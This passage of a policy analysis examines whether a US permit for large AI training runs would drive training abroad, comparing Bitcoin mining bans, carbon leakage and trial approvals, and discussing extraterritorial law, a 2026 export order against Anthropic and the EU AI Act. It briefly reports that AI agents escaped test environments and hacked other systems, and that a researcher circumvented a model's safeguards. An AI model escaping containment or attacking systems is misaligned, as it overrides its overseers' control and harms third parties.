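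Bitcoin's payment system also pushed the total back up. The network pays out roughly the same number of coins however many machines compete for them, so when Chinese miners switched off, everyone else earned more per machine. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the extra profit attracts machines to other countries until the hashrate returns to its old level, provided the ban doesn't permanently change Bitcoin's price. AI training has no such mechanism. If an American company cancels a run, its rivals may gain some customers, but a developer in Norway doesn't automatically earn the money the run would have made. The mining example therefore probably overstates how much training a permit requirement would push abroad.

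### How much mining never left China

Bitcoin mining in China probably never fell to zero. Data from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance showed none there in July and August 2021, then 30 exahashes per second (EH/s) in September. Nobody could have found or built enough hidden sites for that much mining in a month. The Centre thinks it more likely that many miners had kept going and disguised their location.

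Miners can easily disguise their location because the pools infer it from internet addresses. A miner who routes traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another intermediary appears to be in another country. Germany and Ireland together had 9 percent of world mining in August 2021 by this measure, although Cambridge knew of no significant mining in either. Their combined share fell to 5 percent by January 2022, while China's rose. This fits Cambridge's suggestion that Chinese miners first used foreign addresses to hide their location and later felt safe using local ones.

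Cambridge's data also covered only about 37 percent of the Bitcoin network in 2021. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025) checks the data against the fall in total hashrate, which doesn't depend on anyone's reported location. The fall implies that the ban affected 51 percent of Bitcoin's computing power, reasonably close to the 44 percent that Cambridge's map gave China in April. This supports the broad picture but doesn't show how many miners stayed and hid.

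Estimates for recent years vary even more with the method. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) put the United States at 37.5 percent of the world total in January, based on pool data, sales of machines and the software they run. A University of Cambridge survey of 49 mining companies, published in 2025, put the American share at 75.4 percent, but it may undercount illegal miners in China, who have little reason to respond.

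Even so, China's ban has not ended mining there. Philpot estimates the country's hashrate at about 115 EH/s in 2026, nearly the monthly average for the whole network in mid-2021, although newer machines need far less electricity for the same work. Miners hide by using small, scattered sites and power from outside the public grid. A developer could not hide a large training run this way, because the chips have to be connected, whereas mining machines work independently.

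### Leakage under carbon pricing

Economists developed the leakage rate mainly to study climate policy, where it is the increase in emissions outside the regulated countries divided by the reduction inside them. The rate is negative if the policy also reduces emissions abroad, and it exceeds 100 percent if the policy raises global emissions.

The best-studied policy is the EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005. It limits total emissions from about 14,000 power stations and industrial sites. Their owners need an allowance for every tonne they emit and can trade allowances.

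Economists can use models of the economy to forecast leakage before such a policy takes effect. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, combined 25 modeling studies of trading systems around the world. The forecasts ranged from −8 to 90 percent, averaging 27 percent. The forecast rate fell by almost 5 percentage points for each additional 10 percentage points of the world's emissions that a system covered.

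Studies of what companies did have generally found less leakage. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (2021), Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues followed 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned sites covered by the EU's emissions trading system. Multinationals should be the quickest to shift production, since they already have plants in several countries. If the regulated companies had done so, Europe's share of their emissions would have fallen relative to that of the unregulated companies. The researchers found no such shift and could rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent. The regulated companies also cut emissions outside Europe, possibly because they introduced cleaner technology everywhere.

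Trade studies give mixed evidence on whether the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) causes carbon leakage. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no leakage, while *Trade flows, carbon leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Wang and Kuusi) found some with newer data. *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* (Böning, di Nino and Folger) also links the system to higher imports of carbon-intensive goods. Chen and colleagues pooled the trade studies that met their quality standards and found an average effect that was close to zero and not statistically significant.

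Investment is the main exception. Chen and colleagues found a significant shift of investment away from regulated regions, both in Europe and in China's regional trial systems. In China, this happened within about three years, at an average carbon price of only $5 per tonne. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade*, the EU system did not increase investment outside the EU for the vast majority of internationally active German companies. Those that did invest more abroad had relatively little money tied up in buildings and machinery. Italian companies opened a few more foreign subsidiaries, but the larger effect was on how much their foreign subsidiaries produced. AI companies with clusters in several countries could likewise use their foreign sites more heavily without opening new ones.

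### Why the forecasts were higher

The models and the later studies often measure different things. A model of the whole economy includes the effect of European climate policy on fuel prices. If Europe burns less gas, gas becomes cheaper and other countries burn more. That counts as leakage even though no factory has moved, and a study of individual companies can't detect it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also could not count sales that European companies lost to foreign rivals. A study of a training permit could similarly miss new companies that start abroad.

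The EU system was also milder in practice than a uniform carbon price. In its first phase, from 2005 to 2007, governments issued too many allowances and the price collapsed. Later they gave free allowances to the industries they considered most likely to leave. So the low leakage in these years is partly evidence that the protection worked, and a stricter system might have driven out more production.

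A company with a working steel plant won't abandon it over a modest cost, but it may build the next one somewhere else. Such decisions affect emissions only years later, and many models omit them because they don't allow capital to cross borders.

Companies' statements about what they will do are another poor guide. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a survey of about 800 European manufacturers, in which regulated companies were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations, by up to 10 percent, in response to future carbon prices. They also cite a study of French manufacturers, based on official records, which found that regulated companies cut their emissions by 8 to 12 percent without reducing employment or the value they produced. These results add to the reasons for caution about AI companies' warnings, although they don't contradict each other,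 since the survey asked about future prices.

Forecasts of leakage match later evidence best for electricity in the United States, where some states price carbon and their neighbors don't. Chen and colleagues report a model estimate of 45 percent leakage from California's system. Power generation records also suggest leakage, though the estimates vary widely. A utility can replace local power with imports over existing lines, and a developer can similarly rent an existing cluster abroad, without building anything.

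### Do environmental rules move factories?

Economists have debated since the 1970s whether strict environmental rules drive polluting industries to lenient countries, the "pollution haven hypothesis." Early studies found little effect. *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) offered the explanation most relevant here, that the average effect hides large differences between industries.

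A study of 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992 compared each industry's pollution control costs with its net imports (imports minus exports) as a share of what it shipped. Averaged over all industries and trading partners, a 20 percent rise in pollution control costs was associated with an increase in net imports of less than 1 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

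The researchers then measured how hard each industry was to move, using the cost of transporting its products, its investment in buildings and other structures, and its tendency to cluster in one region. They estimated the effect of pollution costs rising by one percentage point, relative to the cost of materials:

| Type of industry | Rise in net imports, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Hard to move | 0.2 |
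| Typical | 0.96 |
| Easy to move | 1.5 |

The effect was proportionally eight times larger in easily moved industries than in hard-to-move ones. Investment in structures explained most of the difference. Cement, glass and pulp plants were among the most expensive relative to output, and book publishing was among the cheapest. The most polluting industries also tended to be the hardest to move, which helps explain why earlier studies found so little effect.

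Higher pollution costs raised net imports from developing countries but not from rich countries, which had similar rules. A permit might likewise have little effect on where developers train if the other countries with large clusters also required one.

*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies that found higher American net imports under stricter rules, and notes that none of them examined how or where foreign production changed. The imports could have come from foreign companies that had never operated in the United States, so these studies can't show that American factories moved abroad.

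### Approval before a clinical trial

Carbon prices and pollution costs make an activity more expensive, but a permit can also be refused, so drug testing is a closer comparison for AI training permits. A company that wants to give an experimental drug to people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to stop the trial. Australia usually requires only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, and some American biotechnology companies run their first trials there. The FDA can accept the results if the trial met its standards.

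The trials moved to Australia show that companies will cross a border for faster approval, but not how many do so for that reason. Australia also refunds part of the cost of research, and trials there can be cheaper for other reasons. There is no good estimate of how many trials would return if the approval rules were the same.

### Comparing training runs with the other cases

Five features help explain why mining moved so much more than manufacturing.

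| Feature | Bitcoin mining in China | Industry under the EU carbon price | US manufacturing under pollution rules | Large AI training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of moving | High | Low for most plants | Varies, but low for the worst polluters | High for a renter, lower for an owner |
| Capacity abroad | Miners found sites within months | Multinationals had foreign plants | Foreign producers already existed | A few large clusters, mostly full |
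| Burden of the rule | Total ban | Modest, with free allowances | About 1% of material costs on average | Depends on the length of review and chance of refusal |
| Need for home customers | None | High, but companies could import | High, but companies could import | High for most, but they could serve users from anywhere |
| Home rule follows the activity abroad | No | No | No | Depends on the law |

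A data center is as expensive and immovable as a cement plant, but a developer who rents one can leave when the lease ends. In the terms used by Ederington and colleagues, renting lets a company in a very capital-intensive industry move almost as easily as a book publisher. A developer that has spent billions on its own clusters at home would be slower to leave, unless it also owned clusters abroad.

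A shortage of capacity abroad limits training much more than it limited mining. Mining machines need little beyond cheap power and an internet connection, so owners could spread them over many sites. Large training runs need large clusters, and few of those abroad are available to rent. The slump in Bitcoin could eventually ease the shortage, since mining companies already have sites with grid connections. Philpot reports that publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and other high-performance computing. But the United States has more mining than any other country, so many of the converted sites will probably be there.

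A permit could be far more burdensome than a typical pollution rule. In the earlier example, applying for one cost about a fifth of the run's chip rental if the review took 30 days, and almost twice the rental if it took a year. A 30-day review would add only about 6 percent if the developer could apply during its preliminary experiments. The European evidence is more relevant to a 30-day review that overlaps with those experiments than to a year of waiting.

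Ederington and colleagues found no sign that industries with high pollution costs were more sensitive to a further increase in those costs. Their test compared how different industries responded to the same increase, and a larger increase would still have a larger effect. The result suggests that regulators should consider how easily a developer can move as well as how much the permit costs.

Needing home customers kept fewer companies from leaving than one might expect, because the rules did not apply to imports. A steelmaker could avoid the EU carbon price by producing in Turkey and still sell in Germany. A permit based only on the location of the computers would likewise let a developer train abroad and sell at home. Bitcoin miners did not need home customers because bitcoin sells at the same price everywhere, so China could not pressure them by closing its market.

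In all three measured cases, the rule applied only inside the home country. A Chinese cryptocurrency miner could switch its machines on again in Texas, and a European manufacturer paid no EU carbon price on what its factory in India emitted. The evidence is therefore relevant to a permit that covers only computers at home, but we can learn very little from it about a permit that also applies when the company trains abroad.

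These cases suggest a range of possible outcomes for a permit limited to domestic computers, but they cannot provide a forecast. At one end, multinationals under a modest carbon price shifted too little abroad for researchers to detect. At the other, foreign miners replaced nearly all the mining that China's ban removed. A developer who expects approval within 30 days has more in common with the multinationals, while one whose application the regulator has refused is closer to the miners. There are too few cases to calculate how much each feature matters, and no industry with good data combines rented equipment, scarce foreign capacity and a permit that the regulator can refuse.

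## Applying the permit to domestic companies wherever they train

Unlike the rules in the previous section, a permit law can apply to a domestic company's training runs abroad. Under such a law, an American company that rented chips in Norway would pay for the move and still have to wait for the review. Training abroad would make sense only if the company planned to break the law and doubted that the government would punish it.

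### Ways to tie a foreign run to the home country

Lawmakers can choose among four connections between a country and a run outside it. US law already uses all of them.

| Connection | US law that uses it | How a developer could break the connection |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's place of incorporation | Space-launch licensing | Incorporate in another country |
| Its headquarters or ultimate parent | Chip controls on Chinese companies | Move the parent company |
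| Control of a foreign subsidiary | Sanctions on Iran | Sell enough of the subsidiary to lose control |
| The citizenship of the people who do the work | Export controls on help for Chinese chip plants | Hire people of other nationalities |

A company's place of incorporation is the easiest connection to a country to check, because it appears in a public register, but also the easiest to change. A law that depends on it alone may miss foreign subsidiaries. A Norwegian company is legally separate from the Californian company that owns it, so a duty on American companies may not cover a training run by the Norwegian one. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have avoided this problem by covering foreign companies that Americans own or control, and the American parent pays the penalty for a violation. Owning more than half of the shares or holding most of the board seats counts as control.

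A rule restricting citizens' work on a foreign project deprives it of workers. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licenses for Americans who help certain Chinese plants make advanced chips, and American engineers at several companies stopped that work. This approach would do less against an AI developer with many foreign employees, and would matter most for American founders who set up a company abroad.

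### The presumption that US laws stop at the border

American courts assume that an act of Congress applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. The leading modern case is *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), in which Australian investors sued an Australian bank in New York over shares they had bought in Australia. Although some of the alleged deception took place in Florida, the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the main US law against securities fraud covers only shares listed on American exchanges and other purchases made in the United States.

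*RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016) sets out the two-step test. A court first looks for a clear sign that the law applies abroad. If there is none, it determines which conduct the law focuses on and whether that conduct took place in the United States. The answer can differ between parts of the same law. In that case, the Supreme Court found that the federal racketeering law covers some crimes committed abroad, but that private plaintiffs can sue under it only for injuries in the United States.

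A U.S. permit law that banned "anyone" from starting a run above 10^26 FLOP without approval would not clearly cover a run in Norway. If a court decided that the law's focus was operating the computers, the run would fall outside it. If the court decided that the focus was the developer's decision to train, engineers who started the run from San Francisco might count as acting in the United States, so the law could apply. The run would probably be over long before the courts settled the question.

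Congress can avoid the problem by addressing foreign runs explicitly, as it did for employment law. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that the federal ban on job discrimination did not protect an American who worked in Saudi Arabia for an American oil company. Eight months later Congress extended the ban to Americans working abroad for American companies or for foreign companies under their control. It made an exception where obeying the ban would break the host country's law. A permit law could include the same exception, and it would rarely apply, because a developer can nearly always obey both countries' laws by not training. Conflict is more likely with local secrecy laws, which might prevent the company from handing over records.

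### The space-launch license as a model

The United States already requires some of its companies to get a license for a dangerous activity in another country. Under section 50904 of title 51 of the US Code, anyone who launches a rocket from American territory needs a license, and American citizens and companies organized under American law need one wherever they launch. Rocket Lab, headquartered in California, launches most of its rockets from New Zealand and gets licenses for them from the Federal Aviation Administration. It also complies with New Zealand's own licensing law.

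A training permit could copy this structure almost word for word, except for the treatment of subsidiaries. An American-controlled company organized under foreign law needs a US license to launch from foreign territory only if the host country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. Under the same rule, an American developer could train abroad without approval by setting up a Norwegian subsidiary. To prevent this, the permit law would have to cover controlled subsidiaries unless the host country required an equivalent permit.

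The launch law also gives the FAA 180 days to decide on an application. In the earlier worked example, a developer whose chips had other work during the review would rather move abroad than wait more than about 147 days. If the law also covered foreign runs, moving would not shorten the wait, so even a fairly slow review would give a law-abiding company no reason to leave, though it would still give new companies a reason to start elsewhere.

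Rocket launches are easier to regulate than training runs. A launch is visible from far away, while a large training run can look much like any other use of a data center. The United States also has a treaty duty to authorize and supervise its citizens' activities in space, and other governments accept that it will do so, but no treaty gives it a similar duty for AI.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

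Lawmakers could also regulate the company instead of the model or the training run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose this for the largest developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They point out that compute thresholds are becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, owed much of its skill to reinforcement learning and to the extra computation it used for each answer. Its smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, although its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

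The rules for counting compute must also deal with failed attempts and any learning that continues after release. Developers can also arrange their work to stay just below the limit. Some dangers don't come from a particular model, such as when a company guards a valuable algorithm badly or fails to notice that a new employee is a saboteur.

As an illustration, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would remove several ways to avoid a permit. Money spent on a cluster in Malaysia would count as much as money spent in Texas, and splitting a run between countries or doing the reinforcement learning abroad would not change the total. Officials could check spending against the company's accounts, whereas they would struggle to count FLOP in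 a foreign data center. The sample wording does not mention foreign operations, so after *Morrison* Congress would need to add language that explicitly covers them.

A developer might respond by dividing its spending among several companies so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that regulators and courts have long dealt with this tactic. Banking regulators treat companies under common control as one, and courts sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do. Because only five to ten American companies are at the forefront of AI, they expect such evasion to be obvious.

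The $1 billion figure would leave out many newcomers. At the rental price used earlier, a startup could train four models a year with 10^26 FLOP each, for about $207 million per run, and stay below the limit if its other research was cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention covering any developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP. That rule would miss a developer's first such model unless it also covered developers that plan to train one.

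They take no position on whether large developers should need permits. The duties they consider possible range from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. But a permit law could use their approach to decide which companies it covers, and require those companies to get approval for each run above the compute threshold, including runs abroad.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

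In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can act against a domestic developer. Executive Order 14409, issued on June 2, set up the voluntary program for showing models to the government before release and disclaimed any mandatory license. Within days, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against misuse.

A researcher at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, formerly the White House's senior AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. A White House official called the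 order "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow, because in the demonstration the company reviewed, the technique uncovered only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

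The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unless Anthropic got a license. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

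On June 26, Commerce restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. It lifted the remaining restrictions, which had lasted 18 days, on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Other developers took notice, and on June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the threat of another such order makes the voluntary program compulsory in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much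 the same conclusion. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the program's rules were still unpublished in October.

The Center for American Progress also calls the letter a stark contradiction of the executive order. Strictly read, though, the order's disclaimer covers only the section that contains it, and Commerce relied on older export laws. A government can therefore promise not to create a license under one law and still impose something similar under another.

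### Was access to the models an export?

Commerce sent an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for a particular export. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly for chip equipment going to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

The letter cited two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, so it is an odd basis for a ban that covers all foreigners.

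The main dispute is whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the existing rules suggest they don't. Inside the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a chatbot's user sees only its answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on those answers, a process called distillation. The essay compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

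Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and considers its authority plausible. He thinks export law fits the model's weights best, but these never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect the company's foreign employees and not its ordinary users. Answers that help someone build a cyberweapon might also count as controlled technology, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. After the letter became public, Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, called it so badly drafted that it might not restrict access to the chatbot at all, according to Gizmodo.

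No court ruled on the order. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case once it could use the models again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing over the order, though it was evidently willing to sue the government, since it was already fighting the Defense Department in court over a separate matter.

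The episode is therefore good evidence that a domestic company will obey an order within hours, even one that rests on doubtful authority. It is weaker evidence about training abroad, because anyone could see whether Fable 5 was online, while officials might not know that a run in Norway had started. In November BIS also avoided the question of whether access is an export. Its rule on Chinese companies that rent computers abroad requires licenses for the chips but not for access to them.

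### Models that American companies train abroad

If an American company trains a model in Norway, US export law may not cover the finished weights. The regulations generally apply to items in the United States, American-made items anywhere, and some foreign items made with controlled American technology. An item is not covered just because an American company owns it. It is unclear whether weights first produced in Norway would count as American-made if the company's engineers wrote the training code in California.

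The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights, now repealed, covered some models that developers produced abroad with advanced chips. Commerce could still act against a single model with another letter like the one in June. It could also create a new category of controlled item, and Mayer Brown suggests doing so under a classification that BIS already uses temporarily for new technologies. Both options would leave a gap because export law controls the transfer of an item, not its creation. If the model stayed on a Norwegian server and only the company's American staff used it, there might be no transfer for Commerce to license. A permit for the training run would apply regardless of what happened to the weights afterward.

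### Could the company leave?

To escape a permit tied to its nationality, a developer would have to stop being an American company. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay by the AI safety organization Redwood Research written before the June order, argues that the president could prevent this without new legislation. The president could use export controls to keep the company's chips in the country, and could use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Violating either the export controls or IEEPA can lead to prison.

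Redwood Research adds that nobody could hide such a move. A leading developer would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees, while smugglers typically ship a few thousand chips at a time. A company that left its American assets behind would lose its lead. The government could press chipmakers to stop supplying the company, and any international bank that wanted to do business in the United States would have to refuse it as a customer.

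The need for American chips is the best supported part of this argument, because so much of the world's capacity is in the United States and US export law applies so widely. But while a leading company needs millions of chips to stay ahead of its rivals, a developer needs only about 32,500 for 90 days to complete one 10^26 FLOP run. A company that left the United States could therefore lose its place among the leaders and still train a model that the permit board would have refused.

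Losing American investment and dollar payments would seriously hurt a company that depends on them. A rich foreign government could replace some of the investment, but not easily the access to banks. The legal basis for these restrictions is also less secure than the essay implies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) requires an unusual threat from abroad, and a company that leaves because of an American permit is at first a domestic problem. Redwood Research expects courts to read this requirement broadly. It considers a recent ruling against President Trump's tariffs inapplicable because the tariffs were taxes, while the restrictions it has in mind are outright bans.

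The essay's weakest claim is that taking the company's models and research abroad would be illegal. The control on weights was not in force then and no longer exists. The president could try to use IEEPA instead, but it exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on TikTok partly because of this exemption. According to the Harvard Law Review, IEEPA is an even weaker basis than export law for restricting access to a model. No court has decided whether a file of weights counts as informational material.

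The president has even less power over the staff. Redwood Research accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with American companies. They may still remember enough for a run above the permit threshold, if they can raise the money and find the chips.

As for political will, the essay compares the departure of a leading AI company to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. The June order supports this view, because the administration acted against a major American company within hours over a much smaller matter. The same administration has allowed more chip sales to China, which seems to show a more relaxed attitude. Redwood Research replies that American companies profit from those sales and that the government can stop them later, but would struggle to bring back a company that had left. This is persuasive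 for the current leaders, though a startup with 50 employees could leave without causing much alarm.

### Gradual moves, allied hosts and new companies

A company could move abroad gradually. It could open a foreign research office, rent a cluster nearby, give the office its most important projects and move the parent company last. Redwood Research expects a backlash against a gradual move too, but each step would look like ordinary business. OpenAI, for example, is already involved in data center projects in Norway and Abu Dhabi.

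American companies have used such paper moves to reduce their taxes. In a "corporate inversion", a company puts a new foreign parent above itself while its managers and most of its business stay where they were. Under a 2004 law, the United States generally still taxes the new parent as an American company if the old shareholders own at least 80 percent of it, unless the group has substantial business in the new country. In 2016 the drugmaker Pfizer abandoned a $160 billion merger that would have moved its parent to Ireland, two days after the Treasury tightened related rules. A permit law could use a similar test to keep covering a developer that moved its parent abroad but kept mostly the same owners.

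An allied government might protect a company that moved to its country. Redwood Research thinks the United States would press its allies to cooperate, as it did over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran. But France resisted in 1982, when the Reagan administration barred foreign subsidiaries of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors anyway, and the subsidiary complied. The US government penalized the subsidiary but lifted the restrictions within five months. France had a direct interest in the pipeline, and a host country might feel as strongly about a leading AI company that had just brought it jobs and prestige.

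A permit is hardest to apply to a new company that starts abroad. Three French researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta in 2023 to found the AI company Mistral in Paris. An American permit based on incorporation, headquarters or control would not have covered it. A clause like the one in the launch law would cover American citizens who founded such a company, and perhaps the company itself if they controlled it. It would not cover French founders, or Americans who held only a minority of the shares.

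### Threats to leave and the race with China

Companies often threaten to leave a place over a new rule. Their later behavior suggests that a complete departure is rare.

| Threat | What the company did |
|---|---|
| In May 2020 Tesla said it would move its headquarters out of California over pandemic restrictions | It moved the headquarters to Texas in 2021 but kept its large Californian factory |
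| In April 2023 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it might leave the United States over unclear rules | It opened an exchange in Bermuda the next month and kept its American business |
| In May 2023 OpenAI said it might leave the EU over the planned AI Act | It said within days that it had no plans to leave, and later opened several European offices |

These are a few well-known examples, not a representative sample. A threat to leave can also work without being carried out, if lawmakers weaken the rule and the company stays as a result. Tesla's case shows the risk of relying on a headquarters test alone, because the company moved its headquarters far more easily than its factory. A permit law that covered both domestic companies and domestic computers would still apply to a developer that moved its head office but kept training in the United States.

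*Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the White House that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but that warning was about a shortage of electricity, not regulation. The American share of new computing capacity has risen since then.

Policymakers in Washington take such warnings seriously because of the rivalry with China. The paper uses "Regulation Sacrifice" to mean the belief that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. It argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that rules slow developers significantly, and that getting ahead brings more security than the missing safeguards would. As evidence against a lasting lead, it cites a popular chatbot ranking on which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

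If leads are that short, the United States loses less when a permit delays a run by a month. But a developer that is refused a permit and starts again abroad could also catch up sooner, so a permit that covers only American companies would be less effective. China has faced a similar choice. Its 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required all such services to get a license in advance. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the final version dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and strict limits on content.

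The rivalry also weakens the companies' threats to leave. A developer that tells Congress that American leadership in AI is vital to national security gives the president a reason to stop it from leaving. Redwood Research concludes that the leading companies can't credibly bargain by threatening to relocate. That seems right for a sudden departure by one of them, but much less so for a slow shift of new work to foreign subsidiaries, which a permit law would have to cover explicitly.

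## Making approval a condition of selling the model

A market-access rule applies according to where a developer offers its model, so it covers new companies that a headquarters test misses. A Paris startup with French founders and a Norwegian subsidiary of an American company would both have to meet it before selling to Americans. The rule also avoids the presumption that US laws apply only within the country, because the sale happens there.

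As a condition of sale, the government can either test the finished model and decide whether to allow its release, or require the developer to have gotten approval before training it. The second condition would let the government enforce a training permit abroad without sending anyone there.

The United States has long used a condition of the second kind for shrimp. A 1989 law bars shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets lack sea turtle protections comparable to American ones. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body objected that US officials applied the law in a way that treated some countries worse than others, but it accepted their revised approach in 2001. The precedent is inexact because trade law may treat online access to a model as a service rather than a good.

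### How the EU AI Act treats a model trained abroad

The EU's AI Act is the most developed market-access rule for large AI models. Under Article 2, it applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one based outside the EU. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay.

Suppose a Singapore company trains a model in Malaysia with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to sell it in Germany. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing in advance, so the notice can be due before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception,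 and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing as a systemic risk.

Before selling the model, the company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's questions. The company itself must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

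Under the assumptions used earlier, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s and costs about $21 million, so the EU threshold reaches many developers that an American threshold of 10^26 would miss. However, the company can start selling without approval once it has met these duties, and the Commission has to act if it objects.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through its public interface or its source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

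The Act already sets one condition on training done abroad. A provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place. A requirement to show a foreign training permit would follow the same logic.

Some developers may try to stay outside the Act by excluding Europe in their terms of use. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes responsible as the model's provider. This protects the market, but the new provider may be unable to fulfil its duties, since it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

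### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Article 2 also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exclusion became important after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the exclusion means the Act does not cover such tests. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's account of a Euronews report. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations as soon as December.

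The Commission could make at least two replies based on the Act's text. First, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that attacks another company's computers has clearly affected the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, which does not fit an escape well. Second, the duties to manage risk and report incidents apply to any model already on sale. If an agent ran on a version of a released model, the company might owe those duties even though the incident happened in a test. This argument is weaker for an entirely new model.

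If the lawyers are right, the Act provides little protection against dangers that arise before a model is released, even when the model is trained in Paris.

### Three bills in Congress

The leading American proposals also focus on the finished model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which first appeared in July.

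| | MONITOR Act | Draft SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main check | Approval before release | Tests before internal or external deployment | Evaluations, with a power to block dangerous models |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company | Independent verification organizations |
| Direct control over development | No, the license concerns release | Possible limits on inputs and on growth in capabilities | No binding federal safety standards |

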